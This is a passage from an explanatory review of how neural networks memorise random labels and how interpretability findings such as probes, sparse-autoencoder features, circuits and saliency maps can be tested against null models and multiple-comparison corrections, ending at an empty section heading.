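A standard compression method that doesn't use curvature removed as many random labels but recovered fewer of the true ones (58.9%). The edit can be made without knowing which labels are random, although the researchers used that knowledge to choose the layers. Editing the first and last layers together worked best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorisation happens only near the output.

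In a language model, the same method cut word-for-word recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on recall of facts, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recalling facts and doing arithmetic therefore seem to fall between applying a rule and looking up a stored answer, much as the idea of memorisation with rules of thumb suggests.

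### A rule underneath the wrong labels

The vision transformer evidently kept much information about the true classes of the pictures it mislabelled. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a more extreme case with addition modulo 113, the rule from the start of this section. They trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs and replaced up to 80% of the training labels with wrong ones.

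A closely related type of network has a known exact solution in which each hidden unit's weights form a wave. The weight for the number $k$ is proportional to $\cos(2\pi\omega k/113 + \varphi)$, with one frequency $\omega$ per unit. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The part they removed still reproduced many of the wrong labels but was little help with new sums.

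This is a real explanation of something inside a network that has memorised thousands of wrong answers, but the training data still contained the rule. For any sum, the label is the right answer with probability 0.2, and each of the 112 wrong answers with probability 0.8/112, or about 0.007. Liu and Lu also knew which waves to look for. When they tried to separate rule from noise without this knowledge, by sorting whole units, the result was better than the unfiltered network but worse than the frequency filter.

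They also observed that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones at the start of training, the opposite of the usual order. They trained on all the examples at once instead of a few at a time, and saw the same reversal on MNIST when they trained this way.

Whether any such rule remains when all the labels are random depends on how the labels are assigned. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, gave every MNIST training picture a wrong label from the other nine classes. The network's test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned which digit a picture was not. A label that is never correct carries $\log_2 10 - \log_2 9 \approx 0.15$ bits about the true class. When the researchers drew labels from all ten classes or shuffled them, the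 predictions didn't retain information about the true class in this way.

The inner layers of a network trained on random labels may still retain information about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes classifiers built on the internal responses of networks trained with shuffled labels. In several cases, a single classifier could both reproduce the shuffled training labels and predict the true labels of new pictures. This doesn't show that the network learned the true classes, because pictures of the same class already resemble each other. The kernel method of Zhang and colleagues classified 54% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly from raw pixels. A layer that merely preserved these resemblances would also let a classifier predict the true classes.

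### Answering with a training example

None of these findings explains why the network returned "truck" for one photograph of a bird. The most direct answer is that the photograph was in the training set with the label "truck", and that without it the network would probably have returned something else. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this with a memorisation score. For training example $i$, with picture $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

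$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big(h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training with } i\big) - P\big(h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training without } i\big),$$

where the probabilities refer to the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. The influence of example $i$ on another picture is the same difference, calculated for that picture's label.

In practice, Feldman and Zhang trained many networks on random subsets of the data and compared the networks trained on a given example with those that weren't. As an invented example, suppose an engineer trains ten networks on 70% of the pictures each, and the mislabelled bird is in seven of the training sets. For each picture, the engineer then counts how many networks return its label.

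| Picture and its label | Seven networks trained with the bird | Three networks trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird photograph itself, "truck" | 7 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Another photograph of the same bird, "bird" | 2 | 3 | 0.29 − 1 = −0.71 |
| A frog, "frog" | 6 | 2 | 0.86 − 0.67 = 0.19 |

The first difference is the memorisation score and the others are influences. The second is negative because the wrong label makes the networks less likely to recognise the same bird in another photograph. The result for the frog is noise, which is why real estimates need far more networks. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each network in their scheme helps to estimate every score, whereas leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples.

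If all the labels are random and the network fits them perfectly, the score should be about 0.9 for every picture, because the network always returns a picture's label if it was trained on that picture and does so one time in ten if it wasn't. Google DeepMind's team suspects that such an answer is uninteresting for a model trained explicitly to memorise, since we already know which labels it had to reproduce. That is true when everyone knows the labels are random, but the score is more useful when one label in ten is wrong and nobody knows which. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, examples with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, so an engineer could use the score to choose which labels to check.

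However, a high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong or that memorising it was useless. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most influential memorised examples from CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the test pictures that these examples had influenced most, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Most of the memorised examples looked like the test pictures they influenced, such as two unusual pictures of the same kind of object. Their score is therefore broader than the sense of memorisation used so far, because it includes memorisation that helps on unseen examples.

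The score can also be too low. In Yagis and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, every slice of a person's brain had the same random label. If one slice is missing from the training set, the network can still infer its label from the person's other slices, so the slice's score may be close to zero even though the label means nothing. Revealing the memorisation would require leaving out all of that person's slices.

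Because retraining is so expensive, researchers often estimate the effect of leaving out an example with an influence function. Cook and Weisberg described this method for statistical models in 1982, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $\ell(z)$ the loss on example $z$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over $n$ examples. Leaving out $z$ changes the weights by approximately

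$$\hat\theta_{\text{without } z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z).$$

A small example is a model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \theta)^2$. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best $\theta$ is the average, 4. The gradient at the last point is $4 - 10 = -6$, and $H$ is 1, so the formula gives a change of $-6/4 = -1.5$ when that point is removed, which lowers $\theta$ to 2.5. The true average without the point is 2, so the estimated change has the right direction and three quarters of the right size.

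The formula is least reliable for a network that has memorised its labels. When such a network gives every training label a probability close to 1, the loss gradient is close to zero for each example, and the curvature is close to zero in many directions. The formula then amounts to dividing one tiny number by another. Retraining on subsets avoids this problem and is still used. For example, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) estimated scores for rare handwritten digits from 100 networks, each trained on 80% of the data.

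Feldman and Zhang tried a different shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already been trained on every example, including those left out of the subset, and had placed the memorised pictures close to others with the same label.

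## How can a particular explanation be tested against noise?

The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues show whether an explanation method responds to training at all, but not whether a particular finding is real. Suppose a researcher reports that unit 212 of a bird classifier detects beaks, because its response correlates at 0.31 with the presence of a beak in 1,000 photographs. To judge whether 0.31 is impressive, we need to know what the same analysis would have found in a network without a beak detector. Such a network is a null model, one built to lack the structure that the researcher claims to have found.

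### From a claim to a p-value

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be false. Here the claim is that training on the true labels gave the network a unit that tracks beaks.
2. Choose a statistic $T$, a number that gets larger the better the claim fits. Here it is the highest correlation with beaks of any unit in the layer.
3. Build $B$ null models, such as networks of the same design trained on shuffled labels.
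4. Run the identical analysis on each of them.
5. Count the null models whose statistic is at least as large as the real network's.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper on statistics in this field, turns the count into a p-value with a standard formula:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T_{\text{null}} \geq T_{\text{real}}}{B + 1}.$$

A small p-value means that null models rarely give a result as large as the real one. The added 1 counts the real network. If the claim is false and the real network is another draw from the same source as the null models, each of the $B + 1$ networks is equally likely to have the largest statistic. The real network therefore has the largest statistic with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the p-value the formula gives in that case. By the same reasoning, the probability of a p-value of $\alpha$ or less is never more than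 $\alpha$.

If three of 99 null networks reach a correlation of 0.31, then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$. With only 19 null networks, the p-value can't fall below $1/20 = 0.05$, even if the real network scores higher than all of them. One more lowers the minimum to $1/21$, or about 0.048. Retraining a small network 20 times is easy, but doing the same for a large language model is infeasible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that some null models need no retraining and take no more compute than a single run of the network on the data.

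Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher searched 500 units and picked unit 212 because it had the highest correlation, the researcher has to repeat that search in every null network and compare unit 212 with the best unit found in each. Comparing it with unit 212 of each null network would be unfair, because those units weren't selected for high correlation.

### Five hundred units, 25 false findings

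Suppose the researcher instead tests all 500 units separately and reports every unit with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If none of them detects beaks, about $500 \times 0.05 = 25$ will still pass.

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a famous demonstration of this problem. In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. Like many analyses at the time, it did not correct for the number of places it tested.

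*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT, replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal responses over each sentence. They then correlated each principal component of each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Although the network was untrained, some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

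The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 units, the threshold becomes $0.05/500 = 0.0001$, which keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. But a p-value that small requires at least 9,999 null models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

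$$p_{(k)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m},$$

and reports the first $k$ findings. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported to at most 5%. If the fortieth smallest of 500 p-values is 0.004 and no later one meets its own limit, the researcher reports 40 units and should expect no more than about two of them to be false.

Null networks also allow a correction that needs less computation. The researcher records only the highest correlation among the 500 units of each null network, then compares every unit of the real network with these maxima. A unit that exceeds all 20 maxima has a p-value of $1/21$, already corrected for the search over 500 units.

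The researchers don't expect the correlations in the random BERT to remain significant after a correction, and they call this the easy case. A harder case is an effect that is much larger than chance would produce but also appears in a random network. No correction removes such an effect, because it isn't due to chance. For example, positive and negative reviews use different words, and even a random network responds differently to different words.

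### Choosing the null model

A finding can beat a null model only if it depends on something the null model lacks, so the choice of null model determines what a small p-value means.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a finding that beats it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Network retrained on shuffled labels | The pictures, the design and the training procedure | The relation between pictures and labels |
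| Network with random weights | The pictures and the design | Training of some kind |
| Network with one layer re-randomised | Everything the other layers learned | What that layer learned |
| Partly trained network, saved during training | The design and the early part of training | The later part of training |

The difference matters for a network that has memorised random labels. Maennel and colleagues found that such training aligns the first layer's weights with the principal components of the pictures. A comparison with random weights would correctly give this alignment a small p-value, because training caused it, but the alignment has nothing to do with the labels. Networks retrained on other shuffles of the same labels are trained in the same way as the memorising network, so a comparison with them would give a p-value of 0.05 or less at most one time in twenty. Of the four null models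 in the table, only retraining on shuffled labels directly tests whether a finding depends on meaningful labels, but it also requires the most computation.

A null model should also keep everything that the claim is not about. In the brain-scan experiment by Yagis and colleagues, where each person had one random label, leakage between slices gave a test accuracy of about 95%. Null networks trained on labels shuffled slice by slice would do no better than guessing, because they could no longer use the resemblance between slices. The real network would beat them all, even though its labels were meaningless. Shuffling the labels between people, so that all of a person's slices still share one label, would avoid this mistake because the null networks would also score about 95%.

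Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, describe a similar trap. They trained 36 small networks to solve 12 equations from physics, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the value of the solution there. They wanted to know whether the networks' internal responses tracked physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. An obvious null model shuffles the quantity's values across all positions and times. Every quantity passed this test by more than five standard deviations.

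Shuffling was a bad null model because it destroys smoothness. With 4,000 test points, the correlation between a response and a shuffled quantity has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.016$, so any correlation above 0.08 is more than five standard deviations from zero. Two smooth functions can have a much higher correlation without any special connection. For example, $x$ and $x^3$ have a correlation of 0.92 between −1 and 1. Almost any network that responds smoothly to position would therefore pass this test.

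Patil and colleagues therefore compared each network with 20 null networks, five untrained and 15 trained on other equations. The null networks also respond smoothly. To pass, a finding had to exceed the 95th percentile of the null results. Of 25 quantities, only 13 now passed when the researchers looked for a single matching feature, and 16 when they used a linear probe on the whole layer. For the heat equation, the null networks had single features that matched the solution as well as those of the network being tested. But for the steepness of a shock wave, a probe on the network being tested explained 85% of the variation, against a null threshold of 42.5%.

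With 20 null networks, this criterion can be slightly looser than the p-value formula. Under the usual way of interpolating percentiles, a network can pass even if one null network scores higher, which gives $p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$. About two of the 25 quantities could then pass by chance, but not 13 or 16. Patil and colleagues also wrote down five predictions before they trained networks on three further equations, and 23 of the 24 checks succeeded. They correctly predicted that the size of the solution, which any network represents, would not score above the null networks by a set margin.

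### Probes can memorise too

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can memorise. If a probe accurately predicts a property from a network's responses, the network may have represented that property, or the probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to distinguish these cases in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

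| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large ones do almost as well on random tags, so their accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout did not help here, but cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten did. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

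*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a puzzling selectivity result. A probe that worked by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tags have no meaning, but a probe can still identify the word from the network's responses and look up its tag. The control score therefore depends partly on the probe and partly on how easily it can recognise words.

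Researchers still use control tasks, and now often include one for each shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, to test how much a probe gains from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by a mean of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

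*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the responses encode the property. But the network may not have learned that property, because random networks can also encode a good deal. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much they encode by comparing probes on trained networks with the same probes on 100 randomised copies.

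Probes predicting the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

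The third experiment tested a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers fitted probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's responses to their names. This time they randomised only the layers above the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The randomised layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it, ending about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. So the model's layers learn something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

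The appendix states that no such false findings can remain after a test against fully random weights. That is too strong, because a valid test at the 0.05 level still lets through one in twenty false findings.

### Features, circuits and algorithms in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the responses of one layer as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Heap and colleagues tested these autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and found that common quality scores often fail to separate trained from random networks. They compared the trained models with the same models before any training, and with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but fed in new random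 numbers each time a token appeared.

The test used 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model was then given more text with some tokens highlighted, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. For the largest network tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Since the control had fully trained weights, the good scores seem to depend mainly on each token having a consistent representation, which random layers preserve.

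Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained networks from the randomised ones by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised networks it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks". In the largest model, only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well.

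Heap and colleagues suggest that the features an autoencoder finds in a random network may correctly describe the simple calculation the network performs. It would still be wrong to attribute that calculation to training.

Other methods look for mechanisms instead of features. A circuit is part of a network that reproduces some behaviour when researchers switch off the rest. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and match its variables to parts of the network. They then copy an internal value from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

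These interventions don't prevent false findings. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that year that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, find explanations for random networks. This is partly because the rule for matching variables to the network can be very flexible. A sufficiently complicated rule can perform the computation itself, much as a large probe can memorise random tags.

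### Does the score notice a wrong description?

A low p-value against a null model means little if the test statistic barely changes when an explanation gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that researchers use to rate short descriptions of single neurons, such as "responds to pets".

In a small example from the paper, a neuron is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds only to the dogs and the cat. The description "pet" is exactly right, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. Recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the description, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". Identifying "pet" as the best description therefore requires a score that accounts for both kinds of error, such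 as intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit and activate divided by the number that do either.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that add noise to the description instead of the network. One randomly deletes half of the labels that mark where the concept is present, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds the same number of false labels at random, which makes it too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language settings.

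| Score | Labels missing | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half of the examples chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and two others that allow for rare concepts. Rare concepts are the main difficulty. If a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 pictures and the description wrongly includes 10 more, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

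One of the most common ways to check a description of a neuron is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so it can't show that a description is too broad. The sparse autoencoder experiment scored descriptions by the area under the ROC curve, which often missed the same fault, although the two studies sampled their examples differently. In one of the randomised models, the description of a feature that responded to the token "lat" began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

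### Testing a single saliency map

A saliency map usually comes with no p-value, and calculating one is hard because an ordinary test doesn't account for our choosing a pixel because it was bright. Suppose an image consists of 100 pixels of pure noise, and we test the brightest one. It is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An ordinary test would give it a p-value of about 0.006, which would be right for a pixel chosen in advance. But the probability that at least one of the 100 pixels is that bright is about 45%.

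Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for this kind of selection. They take the region that a saliency map highlights in a brain scan and compare its average brightness with the same region in a healthy person's scan. Let $Z$ be the difference between the two averages. The corrected p-value is

$$p = P\big(|Z| \geq |z_{\text{observed}}| \;\big|\; \text{the network highlights the same region}\big),$$

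calculated on the assumption that the true averages are equal and only noise separates them. To find the condition on the right, the method varies $Z$, holds everything else about the two scans fixed, and records the values for which the highlighted region stays the same. A network of ReLUs and similar parts is linear in pieces, so the method can calculate the end points of these ranges exactly.

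For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. A Bonferroni correction also controls false findings, but it must account for all $2^n$ possible regions that $n$ pixels can form, so it detected far fewer real differences in the simulations. The method assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent and normally distributed with a known variance.

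However, this tests the picture rather than the network's reasons. If a network has memorised a photograph of a bird as "truck", a map that marks the bird would probably get a tiny p-value, because a bird looks different from the same patch of an empty sky. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends the approach to networks that work on graphs, such as molecules, and compares the highlighted part of a graph with the rest. It interprets a significant difference as a sign that the map captures meaningful characteristics of the graph. That may be true, but the difference doesn't show that those characteristics are connected to the label.

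Occlusion tests check whether the network depends on the highlighted pixels by replacing them, but the result varies with the replacement. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods with such tests on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the ranking changed substantially with the replacement. They also proved that the problem exists for linear models, where gradient times input is among the best methods if the test replaces the pixels with zeros, and the plain gradient is among the best if it adds random noise to them.

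For example, take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (0.1, 0.9). Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 0.9, so gradient times input correctly ranks $x_2$ higher for this kind of change. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 to one feature changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the gradient correctly ranks $x_1$ higher when noise is added.

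Altered pictures also look unlike anything in the training set. Picard and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Hooker and colleagues that performance may therefore drop because the picture is strange, not because information is missing. Retraining avoids this problem. The researcher blanks the highlighted pixels in every training and test picture, trains a new network on the results, and compares its test accuracy with that of a network trained after blanking the same number of random pixels. If the highlighted pixels carried more information about the label, the first network should do worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because the shape of the blanked area can still reveal the label, for example if it has the outline of a bird.

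This check can't distinguish a good map from a bad one when the labels are random. Networks can memorise labels even for pictures of pure noise, so a new network would presumably memorise the labels of the blanked pictures too, whichever pixels were missing. Its test accuracy would stay at the level of guessing whether the map was good or bad. This correctly shows that no pixel carries information about the label, but it doesn't show whether the map describes the original network, because the check tests a retrained one.

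### When several explanations beat the noise

A finding can pass all of these tests and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from estimation error, which makes a result vary with the sample of data, the starting weights or the settings of the analysis. More data, repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons reduce estimation error, but they don't resolve non-identifiability, because the explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

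An example in the paper has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting units to zero and checking whether the output still equals the input. It does when only $A$ is left active, when only $B$ is, and when both are. "The network works through $A$" and "the network works through $B$" are incompatible explanations, but each fits perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small.

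A different kind of experiment can tell these explanations apart. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network returns 1. The explanation that uses only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only $A$, leaving only the circuit with both units. Until someone has done such an experiment, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method happened to return. In a large network, two routes may back each other up only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell them apart.

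## Can explainable black-box models be separated from unexplainable ones?

If several incompatible explanations can fit the same network, it matters how much each one rules out. Some models may be so irregular that an explanation rules out nothing. Researchers have proposed several boundaries between explainable and unexplainable models, but none neatly separates networks trained on true labels from those that have memorised random labels, even though the latter seem obvious candidates for being unexplainable.

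### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues start from what a user knows before seeing any explanation. The user knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees, and sees its prediction at a point $x_0$. The functions that are still possible are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ then leaves a set that is usually smaller,

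$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

For example, suppose the user knows that $f$ is a straight line and that $f(0) = 0.2$. Then $f(0.2)$ could still be anything. If the explanation is the slope, and the slope is 1, only one line fits, so $f(0.2) = 0.4$.

An explanation can rule out a few functions and still not be useful. A decision tree splits its inputs by testing single features, such as whether $x_1$ is at least 0.5. Its output is constant between these cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. A user who learns that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero can rule out only the trees with a cut exactly through $x_0$. Moving such a cut slightly gives a tree that the user cannot rule out and that makes the same predictions on practically any sample.

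The definition therefore compares what the two sets can do on a random sample $S = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of outputs $(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n))$ that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce. The explanation is informative for samples of size $n$ if

$$P\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0,$$

so that, with some positive probability, the explanation makes at least one list of outputs impossible. A method is informative for a class if this holds for every function in the class and almost every $x_0$, once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if it never holds, whatever the sample size. This makes "informative" a weak compliment, because excluding a single list of outputs near $x_0$ is enough to earn it.

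Random labels test the same kind of flexibility. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match coin flips on a sample, and an earlier version of the paper called an explanation informative if it lowered this complexity. The current definition is slightly broader, because it also includes some explanations that don't lower it. Any explanation that does lower it still counts as informative, since an explanation that leaves every list of outputs possible lets the class match any coin flips as well as before, and so leaves the complexity unchanged.

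### Complex classes defeat the usual methods

The results cover gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that describes a box around $x_0$, such as "income above 40,000 and age below 50", together with its precision, the share of inputs in the box that get the same class as $x_0$. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class from $x_0$, ideally the nearest such input. In practice, software searches for a close one but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest.

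| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
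| Counterfactual, not known to be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The gradient fails because a smooth function can have any slope at one point and still take any values at finitely many others. Let $x_0 = 0$, and suppose the sample contains the points 0.1 and 0.2. Compare

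$$g(x) = 0.2 - x, \qquad \tilde g(x) = 0.2 - x + 100\,x(x - 0.1)(x - 0.2).$$

The added term is zero at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the two functions have the same values there. At 0, however, $g$ has slope −1 and $\tilde g$ has slope $-1 + 100 \times 0.02 = 1$. Learning that the slope is 1 rules out $g$ but not its outputs on the sample, because $\tilde g$ has the same outputs. For any sample, the general proof similarly changes the function inside a ball around $x_0$ that is too small to contain a sample point, giving it the required gradient and joining it smoothly to the function outside.

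SHAP uses outputs from a much larger part of the input space, so its failure is less obvious. The theorem covers the version that fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. Its scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep tree can then give each sample point its own tiny box with any output, without changing any of the outputs that SHAP uses.

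The proof of the positive result relies on the fact that a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can divide the inputs into only that many boxes. This limit also makes the result weak. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the proof then requires a sample of about a million points to guarantee that SHAP rules anything out.

An anchor with precision 1 and a nearest counterfactual are both exceptions because they determine the class throughout a region. If the nearest input with another class is 0.3 away, every input closer than that has the same class as $x_0$. A counterfactual that isn't guaranteed to be the nearest determines the class at only one point.

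Günther and colleagues show that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explained points, except for anchors whose boxes overlap. A sufficiently rich class always contains a function that satisfies every explanation and behaves arbitrarily everywhere else on the sample.

### What a limit on curvature adds

Now suppose that the user knows the function's curvature is at most 2, meaning that its slope changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. This excludes $\tilde g$, whose curvature at 0 is 60. Let $f(x_0) = 0.2$ and let the slope at $x_0$ be 1. At a distance $t$ to the right, the slope is still at least $1 - 2t$, so

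$$f(x_0 + 0.2) \geq 0.2 + \int_0^{0.2} (1 - 2t)\, dt = 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04 = 0.36.$$

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.44. If the user had known only the prediction and that the slope stays between −3 and 3, the value could have been anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. If the sign of the output decides the class, the explanation also lets the user determine the class from about 0.17 to the left of $x_0$ to about 1.17 to the right, because the lower limit, which is $0.2 + t - t^2$ on the right, stays positive over that range.

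A limit on slope alone wouldn't be enough, because a function can oscillate rapidly without ever being steep. ReLU networks don't satisfy any limit on curvature, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so the positive result for smooth functions doesn't directly cover them.

### The random-label twin gets the same verdict

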